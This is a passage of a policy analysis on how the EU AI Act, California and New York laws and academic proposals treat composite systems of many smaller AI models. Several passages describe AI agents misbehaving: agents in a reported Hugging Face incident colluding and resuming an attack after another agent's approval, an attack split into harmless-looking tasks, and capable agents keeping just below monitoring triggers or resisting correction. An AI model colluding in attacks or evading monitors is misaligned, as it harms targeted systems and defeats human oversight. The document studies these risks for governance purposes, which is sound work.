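An operator could take two models of the same design, each trained with 6 × 10^24 operations (60% of the European threshold), and merge their weights, for example by averaging each number in one model with the matching number in the other. The result is a single model of the same size. Under paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines, the training compute behind all the merged weights counts toward the new model's total. That total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that the merged model carries systemic risk.

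The operator could instead leave both models unchanged and write an orchestrator that sends questions to each. Each model keeps its own total of 6 × 10^24, so neither reaches the threshold. This conclusion is an interpretation, because the annex on counting compute does not discuss orchestration.

The table adds two cases in which one model helps train the other. In both, the second model's own training takes 6 × 10^24 operations.

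| What happens to the two models | Compute that counts towards 10^25 | Basis in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The operator merges their weights | 1.2 × 10^25 for the merged model | Paragraph 121 |
| An orchestrator calls both | 6 × 10^24 for each, separately | None; an interpretation |
| The second learns to imitate the first | 6 × 10^24 for the second | Paragraph 122 |
| The first grades the second's answers during training | 6 × 10^24 for the second | Paragraph 122 |

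A regulator could try to argue that orchestration should count too. Under the guidelines, providers should generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and an orchestrated model can do more with a partner than alone. But the items that the annex lists for inclusion all help produce a model's weights, and an orchestrator does not change those weights. The Act also describes models as components that become AI systems when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Two models and an orchestrator fit that description of a system better than the description of a single model.

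The distinction between merging models and orchestrating them is easy to administer but does not follow danger closely. Averaging two models produces one that may be no better than either, while an orchestrator keeps both and can combine their strengths. Neither combination is likely to match a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The provider of the merged model could use that fact to contest the presumption, which would not apply to the orchestrated pair.

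Neither paragraph 121 nor the rest of the guidelines specifies how many times to count the compute of a base model when fine-tuned versions of it are merged. Most people who merge models start from versions of the same base, because the weights of separately trained models rarely line up. If the base took 9 × 10^24 operations and each of two versions added 1%, the total is 9.2 × 10^24 if the base is counted once and 1.8 × 10^25 if it is counted twice. Counting it once is more sensible, because the developer trained it only once.

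It is also unclear who has to notify the Commission. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, an outsider who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Averaging the weights of two models takes almost no compute. But if the compute used to train the second model counts as part of the modification, the operator has added 100% of the original amount and becomes the provider. If it does not count, the merged model could exceed the threshold without a provider who is clearly responsible for it.

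### Fine-tuning and distillation

The one-third rule also applies to fine-tuning. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a third is about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, far more than most companies use to adapt a model. An operator who used that much would probably also cross the European threshold, because the guidelines count the compute used to produce any weights that a developer starts from, and the total would be about 1.05 × 10^25. The same would happen with any model trained with more than 7.5 × 10^24 operations.

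Operators who write prompts, connect tools or run a thousand copies use no training compute, so they never become providers of the model, however much those additions improve it. This rule is more lenient than Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to count fine-tuning above 15%. The European Commission says it chose the rule to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burdens.

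Distillation gets a similar exemption, because the compute that trained the larger model does not count. If the small model learns from text that the larger one wrote and the developer keeps that text private, the compute used to write the text does count, but it is usually small. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would use about 1.4 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, or 1.4% of the European threshold. The guidelines do not include the lower threshold for distilled models that Pistillo and Villalobos wanted, so an operator can build a composite system from models distilled from frontier models, and each one's compute total will include little more than its own training.

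### Designating a model below the threshold

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission says this power is for models that may pose systemic risks without reaching the compute threshold.

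The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act suit composite systems better than the compute threshold does. The European Commission notes in its published answers about the Act that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation. An orchestrator's tools arguably include the other models it can call. On that reading, the Commission could designate a small model trained to direct others, based on what the whole group can do. It would still need evidence about the group, which the model's developer may never have tested.

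Designation also has three limits that matter for composite systems:

- The Commission designates a model, and the duties go to that model's provider. If a company built a dangerous swarm from Qwen-2.5 72B, designating the model would put duties on Alibaba, which might know nothing about the swarm, and would leave the company that runs it without any.
- The standard moves. The guidelines do not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level, so a model has to keep pace with the frontier to qualify. A swarm that can find unknown software flaws stays just as dangerous when a better model appears, but the case for designating its components gets weaker.
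- The duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. By then people may already have downloaded an open model many times, and the provider cannot recall those copies.

For components that carry systemic risk, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already covers groups of agents. Providers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Nugteren's brief *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* finds that the code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that providers must evaluate. The code also calls for techniques that keep "ecosystems" of agents safe, and covers a model's ability to interact with other AI systems.

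Nugteren, who also works at Microsoft AI, considers tests of one model's tendencies insufficient. She cites the 2024 research on misusing combinations of safe models, in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B together produced software with security holes in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for each model alone. Claude 3 Opus was a frontier model, and Llama 2 70B was probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Under the code, only the provider of the frontier model would have to consider such combinations. If both models were below the threshold and undesignated, neither provider would have to.

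### When the law looks at the whole

The EU's AI Act treats a system's parts as a whole when it classifies the system by intended use. It places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including any that a provider intends for certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, or justice and democratic processes. This classification does not depend on training compute.

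The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several AI systems within a larger one as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The rule is meant to stop providers from avoiding regulation by splitting a system into harmless-looking pieces. The draft extends the same principle to agents that act together for a high-risk purpose.

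Suppose a company screens job applicants with three small models. One extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with the job description, and the third ranks the candidates. The extraction model might fall outside the high-risk rules if used alone, because the Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks. Under the draft, the rules cover it here because its output feeds into the ranking. They would not cover a fourth model that only schedules the company's meeting rooms, since it is separate and does not affect any applicant.

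This rule regulates a composite system as a whole, which the compute threshold never does, and it would apply even if every component were below 10^23 operations. But it depends on the system's purpose, so it covers a hiring tool made of weak models but not a powerful system with an unlisted purpose. For example, a swarm that searches commercial software for security holes is not in any of the eight areas unless its provider offers it for a listed use, such as protecting critical infrastructure.

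General-purpose swarms may also fall under the rule because of how their providers present them. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. A product like Moonshot AI's agent swarm could therefore become a high-risk system, whatever its model's training compute. An outsider who takes a general assistant already on the market and changes its purpose to screening job applicants also becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow.

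Those duties include managing risks, keeping logs, ensuring human oversight and registering the system. They would make a composite system more visible to regulators. But they focus on the system's intended use, so they are a weak substitute for the broad evaluations of dangerous abilities that apply to the largest models.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will cover the eight sensitive areas from 2 December 2027 and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are not binding, and the Commission invited comments on them until 23 July 2026, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

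Some rules for systems are already in force. Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain practices, including harmful manipulation, whether a system uses many small models or one large one. Since August 2026, providers have also had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* points out that this rule does not apply to an agent that talks only to other machines. In a composite system, therefore, the agent that talks to the customer has to identify itself as AI, but the customer need not be told that other agents contributed to the answer.

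The European Commission has not settled how these rules apply to agents and describes its regulatory thinking on them as "only preliminary at this stage", so its position may change. It does not currently treat agents as a separate legal category, because the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly argues that existing rules address the particular risks of agents in principle, but that applying them needs dedicated analysis. Bertuzzi's *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called agents "mainly" general-purpose AI systems in April 2026, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing their new risks.

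Agents with different owners are the hardest case. The draft rule on combined systems assumes a configuration with an intended purpose that somebody chose. Nugteren notes that the rule does not cover risks from interactions between separately controlled agents, because no single configuration has the high-risk purpose. A group of such agents would therefore fall outside both the compute threshold and the rule for combined systems, although each owner might have duties for their own agent. Other laws would cover some of the harm. Competition law, for example, may be better suited to pricing agents that collude.

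### Incidents with several causes

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on the article for assuming that one system causes each incident. Two of the three writers work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI agents interact. One of the paper's examples is the rise in German petrol prices. No single pricing program had failed, so there would be nothing to report under a rule that depends on finding a faulty system.

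Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object to the draft's focus on single occurrences. They argue that the 2025 hacking campaign built around Claude Code would not clearly have been a reportable incident under the draft, because the attackers split their work into tasks that each looked harmless and the damage came from the combination. The same problem would arise in a composite system of small models where an orchestrator divides a harmful project among agents that are each given one step.

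The criticism is strongest when the agents belong to different companies, because each provider reports only what appears in its own logs. With one operator, the draft rule on combined systems helps because a regulator can treat the whole system as having failed, provided it served a high-risk purpose. Nugteren adds that the law also divides reports by subject. Providers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, so an incident that involves both a model's tendencies and the way someone deployed it could end up in two separate files.

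Finding the agent at fault is difficult even with complete records. Nugteren cites a 2025 study of failed tasks in groups of language-model agents. The best AI method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the step where the task went wrong 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. A provider that sees only its own agent's messages would do worse. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also note that the draft gave outsiders, such as researchers and users, no way to report incidents, although they may be the first to notice a pattern across several companies.

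According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models and any system a provider builds on its own model, while national authorities oversee most other systems. If Moonshot AI sells a swarm of its own model in Europe, the AI Office oversees both the model and the swarm. If a company in Europe builds a swarm from downloaded Qwen models, the AI Office oversees Alibaba as the models' provider, and a national authority oversees the company's system.

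The European Commission's AI Office has so far concentrated on model developers. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some of these requests concerned safety and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies train frontier models, so they were obvious companies to ask, but the Commission would have no such starting point for a swarm of downloaded models on private hardware.

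### State laws in the United States

American lawmakers considered composite systems before they had any frontier AI law in force. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered "derivatives" of those models, including a copy of a covered model combined with other software. If a company had connected a covered model to search tools and ten smaller models, the combination would have contained a derivative, and the bill's rules would still have applied to the covered model within the new system.

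The definition applied only if at least one component was above the threshold, so a system made entirely of smaller models contained no covered model and no derivative of one. The bill also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, including other models, if the covered model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause the harm. That exclusion is a reasonable rule about responsibility, but it confirms that the drafters saw the large model as the source of danger.

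Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He warned in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The warning applies even more clearly to systems built from several smaller models, although he was not writing about models working together.

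A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still uses a compute threshold. It has applied since January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition does not mention distillation or merging. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents and publish certain information when they release a model. Those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

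An operator that assembles smaller models has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, and the operator has not trained any model. Adding up the components' training compute would change little, since even the ten models in the earlier worked case total less than the California threshold.

SB 53 covers composite systems better when they contain frontier models, because the developer's duties extend to what those models do after release. Its definition of catastrophic risk can include harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model materially contributed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on frontier models from a company that also operated the agents, so that kind of system has an obvious responsible party under California law, unlike a swarm of open models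 each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, with a minimum training cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That clause would have covered some small components that the European rules leave out, but not those distilled for less or trained independently. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it closer to SB 53 and replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test of $500 million. With or without the distillation clause, the duties fall on developers of frontier models, not on an operator who only connects models that other companies trained.

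Another state's law, including Illinois' SB 315, would cover such an operator only if it counted the compute of separate models together or placed duties on someone who trained none of them. Ordinary computer crime laws still apply to a company whose swarm breaks into someone else's systems, but they do not require the company to test the swarm beforehand or tell a regulator that it exists.

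## Proposals to regulate the whole system

Laws built around compute thresholds place few duties on an operator who only connects models that other companies trained, so several researchers and institutes have proposed attaching duties to something larger than a model. Any such proposal has to specify the regulated unit (what the duty attaches to), what triggers the duty, who must carry it out, and how a regulator would find out that a system exists.

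Suppose a firm with 15 employees sells a service that searches software for security holes. It downloads twenty open-weight models, each trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and writes an orchestrator that divides the work among them and has some models check what others find. The firm runs 50 copies of each model on rented servers, a thousand instances in all. If each model has 70 billion parameters, the system would need at least 22 A100 chips and perhaps a hundred, by the earlier estimate. The firm has trained nothing and broken no law, but an attacker could use the same system to find holes to exploit. Nobody has shown that such a system can match a frontier model, so a good rule would give someone a reason to check whether the firm is dangerous without presuming that it is.

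### Rules for systems with one operator

Five kinds of proposal suit a system that one operator assembles and runs.

| Proposal | Regulated unit | Trigger | Who has the duties | How a regulator finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System governance | A system built on existing models | A large gain over the underlying model | The company that built the system | By picking it out from many system builders |
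| Capability thresholds | The assembled system | A dangerous result in tests | The operator | From the tests, if someone runs them |
| Autonomy limits | The linked actions of all the agents | A longer chain of actions than evidence supports | The developer or deployer | From documents submitted before deployment |
| Weighted index | An AI system | A score, with no cut-off set | Not specified | By assessing 13 factors |
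| Entity-based regulation | A company | Yearly spending, for example $1 billion | Large developers | From the company's spending and disclosures |

Goemans and colleagues want the company that builds a system to share responsibility when its additions make the system much more capable than the underlying model. That company would test its system and add safeguards, as the largest developers do for their models, and the model's developer would help by documenting its own tests. Most products would be exempt, because a language-learning app or a customer-service agent does not extend what the best AI can do. Goemans and colleagues most want system builders to act in coding, machine-learning research and cybersecurity, so the security firm fits their description.

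However, a gain over the underlying model is a poor trigger by itself. Suppose the best of the firm's twenty models finds 5% of a set of planted software flaws, the whole system finds 20%, and a frontier model alone finds 40%. The firm has quadrupled its best model's detection rate but still built something weaker than a product anyone can rent. A workable rule would need to measure both the gain, to show who is responsible for an ability, and the level reached, to show whether that ability is dangerous.

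The regulator would also have to find the firm, which Goemans and colleagues concede is difficult because there are so many system builders. A developer that publishes its weights does not know who will combine them or with what. Goemans and colleagues also expect critics to say that system governance is premature and would spread scarce resources thinly. They answer that regulators who wait until model-level rules have clearly failed will have nothing ready to replace them. That is a good reason to prepare, but it does not solve the problem of identifying the firms.

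### Testing the assembled system

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies accepted the principle of a capability threshold for systems when they promised to define the point at which severe risks from "a model or system" become intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take up that promise in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, but they write mainly for model developers and regulators and set aside the systems that others build later. They explain that one large general-purpose model usually plays the central role in a product, but the security firm has no such model.

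Raman and colleagues, of the University of California, Berkeley, advise developers to test how models interact. But the developers of the firm's twenty models could not do this for it. Twenty models form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more, even before anyone varies the prompts or tools. Only the operator knows which combination it will run, so a capability threshold for composite systems has to require the operator to test that combination.

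A public testing institute could still assess the risk from these systems without finding any operator. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. An institute could test open models as a group in this way, by giving a skilled team a hundred rented chips and a month to build the most dangerous system it could from models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The result would help regulators decide whether firms of this size deserve their attention.

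A threshold that depends on test results gives people a reason not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make this objection about large developers, who might avoid investigating their own models if a dangerous finding brought new duties. The incentive not to test would be at least as strong for a 15-person firm with no safety staff and no public reputation to protect. The duty to test therefore needs a separate trigger that the operator can't avoid by staying ignorant, such as working in cybersecurity or letting agents act for long periods without approval.

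### Limits on autonomous action

Osogami's limit on unapproved actions is a trigger of the second kind. Before deployment, a developer or deployer would submit a list of the actions its agent may take alone, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter chains of actions are safe. A regulator would review these documents and decide.

The limit covers the linked actions of a whole group, so it accounts for composition, which a compute threshold does not. Suppose the regulator allows chains of 100 actions, and the firm assigns twenty agents to one job, each of which takes 50 actions. Every agent stays within the limit, but together they take 1,000 actions. The firm's orchestrator can count them, since it assigns the work. Osogami's proposal covers the firm regardless of its size or its models' training compute, provided the firm submits its documents.

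The result depends heavily on which actions count. Osogami would let regulators ignore steps that barely affect the outside world, such as generating a word, and count those that do, such as calling another company's software. Under that rule, the million moves that Meyerson and colleagues' small-model system made in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle would not count, which seems right. But the operator writes both the list of actions and the counting rule. Osogami expects operators to define actions sensibly because they want their agents to be useful. The same motive could lead them to define actions broadly, and a single action called "run this program" can contain thousands of steps.

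The evidence would also be hard to gather. If an operator sees no catastrophe in n independent runs, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a catastrophe, and the operator would need new evidence each time it asked for a longer limit. A small firm could not afford this, so in practice the proposal would hold it to short chains until larger companies had shown that longer ones were safe. Osogami says the proposal is meant to slow the growth of autonomy. A dishonest operator could remove the counter, and Osogami relies on legal penalties to deter that.

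### A score instead of a threshold

Watson's *Beyond Compute* (2025) proposes an index that includes factors a single compute threshold leaves out. An assessor rates a system from 0 to 10 on each of 13 factors, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. Training compute has a weight of only 7%. Inference compute has 9%, autonomy 11%, emergent capabilities 11%, scaffolding and tool use 4%, and unusual designs, including swarms, 7%. The security firm can raise its system's ratings on the last five of these factors, which together carry 42% of the weight, by connecting its models.

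Adding the ratings hides extremes. A system that scores 10 on autonomy, 10 on deceptiveness (which has a weight of 8%) and zero on everything else would get 1.9. A system that scores 2 on every factor would get 2.0, so a regulator who used the index to decide where to look first would start with the second system. The index also includes value alignment, rated by how well a system's goals fit human values, so better alignment would raise a system's total unless assessors reversed that scale.

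Watson gives the weights and the formula but no score at which duties would begin. The firm would probably rate highly for autonomy and for using open models, but its score would impose no duties. Even with a cut-off, someone would have to find the firm and assess 13 factors, and researchers don't yet know how to measure several of them reliably, including deceptiveness. The index would work better as a checklist for inspectors than as a way to decide which systems have duties.

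### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, propose regulating the company as a whole. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced AI models in the past calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered companies might have to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything they train, store or deploy, and disclose major decisions between reports. Financial regulation similarly covers the company, because a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

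Their argument relies partly on composite systems. They ask whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. The two might be very dangerous together even if neither is alone. A rule that applies to the whole company would cover the pair, whichever model crosses a threshold.

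Brundage's *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* adds that companies change more slowly than their products. Brundage believed at the time that no leading AI company had publicly updated its safety policy more than four times, while each had launched more systems than that over the same period. Inspecting companies also helps against cheating. Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently during emissions tests, which an inspector who looked only at a car in the laboratory could not discover.

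One of Brundage's examples closely resembles the case of the security firm. A large volume of requests about flaws in a piece of open-source software might come from its maintainers, who want to fix the flaws, or from a government agency that wants to exploit them. The requests look alike, so someone has to investigate who is sending them and why. A swarm that searches for security holes requires the same kind of investigation, and an investigator would learn more by visiting the firm than from any test of its models.

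But a spending test would never lead an inspector there. At the earlier rate of $13,000 a month, multiplied by five to allow for idle time, the firm would pay about $780,000 a year for servers, less than a thousandth of $1 billion. That spending would not count anyway, because the sample definition covers only work to develop or train models. A bank that spent $2 billion a year running swarms of downloaded models would also fall outside it. The $500 million revenue tests in California's law and New York's amended act would miss the firm for the same reason.

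Lowering the figure would not help much, because a figure low enough to reach the firm would also cover many ordinary businesses that employ a few machine-learning engineers. Ball and Ramakrishnan see exempting small companies as a benefit, because it protects start-ups and concentrates scarce expertise where it is most useful.

Proponents argue that regulators could deal with large companies that divide their spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already look through such arrangements, for example with common control tests in banking and the integrated enterprise test in labour law, and evasion would be easy to spot with only a handful of companies at the frontier. But the security firm has not evaded anything, since it is small because assembling models costs little.

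Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap, writing that "we do not have any very good answer" if dangerous capabilities spread to many actors behind the frontier. A second entity-based scheme might work if there were only a few such actors. With more actors, governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close international cooperation. Goemans and colleagues want companies to have internal safety functions, and stricter versions of their proposal would also require companies to register or obtain a licence. They concede that this approach is hard to apply to open-weight models or where responsibility is scattered, and that licensing may favour established companies.

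Both papers therefore also recommend making society harder to harm. That could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological weapons, and finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them. Such measures work even when the operator is unknown. They also need systems much like the security firm's, which is a reason to avoid rules that would make its system impossible to run.

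### Networks with no single operator

When agents belong to many owners, no single company can be responsible for the whole system. Proposals for such networks set requirements for the individual agents, the infrastructure they use, or the market in which they interact.

| Proposal | Regulated unit | Trigger | Who has the duties | How a regulator finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered guidance | A deployment of agents | The decision to deploy | The deploying organisation, voluntarily | No set method |
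| Agent IDs and registries | Each agent | Dealing with other owners' agents | The agent's owner | From the registry |
| Cloud duties | A customer's use of a cloud service | Renting chips, or signs of misuse | The cloud provider | From the provider's records |
| Market safeguards | A market of agents | Entry, then unusual activity | Owners and the market's overseers | From the market's logs |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contains the most detailed official account of who can act in each setting. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared it for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026 without committing itself to any policy. The report sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations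 accept common rules, for example on a shared platform. In open environments, no authority covers everyone, and an agent should distrust the agents it meets until it can verify something about them.

The security firm starts in the first tier, where it can decide what its models may do and require them to pass work along in a fixed format. It can leave that tier without noticing if a customer sends its own agent to negotiate a contract or deliver code, because the system then includes an agent that the firm doesn't control. The Gradient Institute warns that organisations may misclassify such systems because they assume the customer is a person.

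The framework helps an operator decide whether and how to deploy, but it imposes no requirements. It cites Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI among the guidance on single agents, which organisations should have in place before they connect several. Guidance can help a careful firm, but an operator who doesn't care about the risks can ignore it, and regulators gain no new information about either.

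The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (September 2026) announces proposals that grew out of a workshop the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They fall into five areas:

- Identify agents through standard IDs and registries.
- Evaluate how agents behave with other agents, including hostile ones.
- Monitor them continuously, with automatic containment.
- Report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
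- Use liability, insurance and purchasing standards as incentives for good behaviour.

The memo's full title includes the word "thresholds", but the announcement gives no number of agents, operations or dollars at which duties would begin. The fifth area may be the most likely to affect the security firm. The firm's customers already know that it exists and could refuse to buy from it if it had not tested its whole system, but this would not affect an operator with no customers.

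### Identities for agents

Most of the other measures depend on knowing who owns each agent. The Google DeepMind team that proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis has described how a registry could work. Each agent would have a cryptographic key, listed in a central directory that links it to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. The agent would sign its messages with the key, so recipients could check the signature and look up the owner. Agents created by other agents would have to carry the same link.

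In the Hugging Face incident, one agent resumed an attack after another posted an approval on their message board. A signature could have shown that the approval came from an agent with no authority to give it. But it would not have prevented agents from cooperating under their real names, as many of them did.

The objection to registries is that people with bad intentions won't register. Anyone can run a copy of an open model without registering it. A registry therefore works only if enough websites, banks and software services refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The security firm would then have to register any agent that fetched code from a customer, but not the hundreds that only communicated with one another on its servers. A regulator would learn that the firm operates an agent, but not that the agent relies on a thousand instances.

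### Duties on cloud providers

The firm's cloud provider does know roughly how much computing the firm uses. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways cloud providers could help with oversight, but doubt that any would be easy.

One option is to verify who each customer is. That would give a regulator the firm's name and the number of chips it rents, though critics argue that such checks conflict with privacy rules. Another is to inspect content. A provider that runs the model itself could scan requests automatically and keep records only where a precise filter suggests misuse, such as work on a pathogen. But the security firm runs its own models on rented hardware, and inspecting that activity without exposing trade secrets might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it.

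The third is to watch for unusual patterns of use. Goemans and colleagues think this might work for detecting searches of code for vulnerabilities, a task that can be misused and benefits from heavy inference, but they are unsure whether the amount of inference would stand out. In this case it probably would not, because a company running a moderately busy chatbot could also keep a hundred chips occupied.

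The methods work best together. A spike in computing use, a warning from a content filter and a customer with no plausible reason for either could together justify a closer look. The security firm would pass this check because its stated business involves heavy analysis of software, but an attacker posing as a security firm might pass too.

Still, cloud records are the best way so far for a regulator to find such a firm. They cannot show what the firm has built, but a regulator could use them to decide whom to ask. Combined with a duty to test systems in areas such as cybersecurity, they would cover the twenty-model firm as long as it rents its chips. If it bought its own hundred chips, the regulator would lose this source of information.

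### A market with safeguards built in

The DeepMind paper on the patchwork hypothesis goes further and proposes designing the market in which agents trade. Its plan has four layers: rules built into the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance. The paper argues that no single layer is enough, but that together they could be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Several of the safeguards use AI to judge or monitor other AI, so shared errors between models are as much a problem here as in voting.

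**Gated sandboxes.** Agents would trade inside a controlled environment with defined entrances and exits. They would reach outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check consequential outputs, such as payments, before they took effect. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which develops the idea of sandboxed agent markets, concedes that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless and that a porous one always carries some risk of spreading a crisis to the real economy. Human checks also become expensive quickly. If a thousand agents each needed a decision every ten minutes, and a reviewer took two minutes over each, the market would need 200 reviewers on duty at all times.

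**Circuit breakers.** Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and an agent market could do the same when messages between agents surge, one group takes over resources, or agents start inventing new tools at an unusual rate. The response would begin with higher fees or slower connections for the agents involved and could end in a general pause. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which suggests automatic triggers can work, at least within one company. In a market, capable agents might learn to stay just below a known trigger, so the DeepMind team wants the exact conditions to change and remain secret. Secret conditions are harder to defend as law, because a business whose activity had been frozen would want to know which rule it had broken.

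Under **dynamic capability caps**, the market would isolate a group of agents and ration its resources if the group suddenly did much better on test tasks, created new agents rapidly or took a large share of the computing power. Fixed barriers would back this up by preventing, for instance, agents that run code from directly calling agents that hold data. The caps respond to what a group can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train its models. But a sudden jump in ability may have an innocent cause, such as many agents switching to a better model on the day it is released.

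**Taxes.** The plan would tax excessive or dangerous concentrations of computing power so that no group of agents could outcompete everyone else and then resist correction. A tax on each owner would need the identity registry, because owners would otherwise split their computing among many names. The security firm, with a hundred chips, would owe nothing. The team also suggests very small taxes on messages between agents to discourage spam. At one cent each, the 70,000 messages and files on the Hugging Face attackers' board would have cost about $700, so a tax that honest traders could afford would not deter a determined group.

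**Graph analysis.** Overseers could draw the market as a graph, with agents as points and their exchanges as lines, and look for a cluster that is becoming what the team calls an "intelligence core". Suppose a market has 10,000 agents, each of which deals regularly with ten others, so that about 0.1% of all possible pairs are in regular contact. A group of twenty agents in which 152 of the 190 possible pairs (80%) were in regular contact would stand out. Because such a group could be an emerging core or one company's accounting department, the team would also look for sudden jumps in problem-solving and a build-up of resources.

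The plan relies on money set aside in advance for harm that no single agent caused. An agent would deposit a bond before accepting a high-stakes task and forfeit it if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. Insurers would charge riskier agents more. The plan also suggests group liability for collectives of agents, similar to the liability companies already have under the law.

All these safeguards apply only to agents that enter the market. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut careful ones. The DeepMind team hopes that buyers will pay extra for certified agents, but admits that pricing risk in advance is difficult. The security firm has no need to enter the market, except perhaps to sell its reports. Its twenty models would exchange messages on rented servers, and the market's graph would show at most one agent. The safeguards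 are designed for a network that grows out of trade between strangers, and they would miss a composite system that one operator assembled in private.

### Where a system ends

Any rule that regulates whole systems must define a system, and the obvious definitions are far too broad. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a multi-agent system as one in which two or more agents can affect what the others do or know. That definition is sensible for an engineer who wants to anticipate failures, but it sets no natural limit on what counts as a single system in law. If an agent hires three others, and each new agent hires three more, ten rounds of hiring produce a system of 88,573 agents, which may belong to thousands of owners.

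Suppose the security firm's orchestrator calls another company's translation agent for ten seconds to translate comments in a customer's code, and that agent calls a third company's dictionary agent. It is unclear whether the regulated system now contains twenty models or twenty-two. If the firm tested its system last month, the test covered a different combination of models. Watson would let agents create sub-agents only with human agreement, which would keep the system's membership stable but require a person to approve every addition.

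A broad definition also covers ordinary software. An email program may contain one model that filters spam, another that ranks search results and a third that suggests replies. Because their outputs affect one another, a law on "two or more models working together" would cover the program. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar problem with Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required paperwork for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs and services. They argue that it could have applied to a small business that advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

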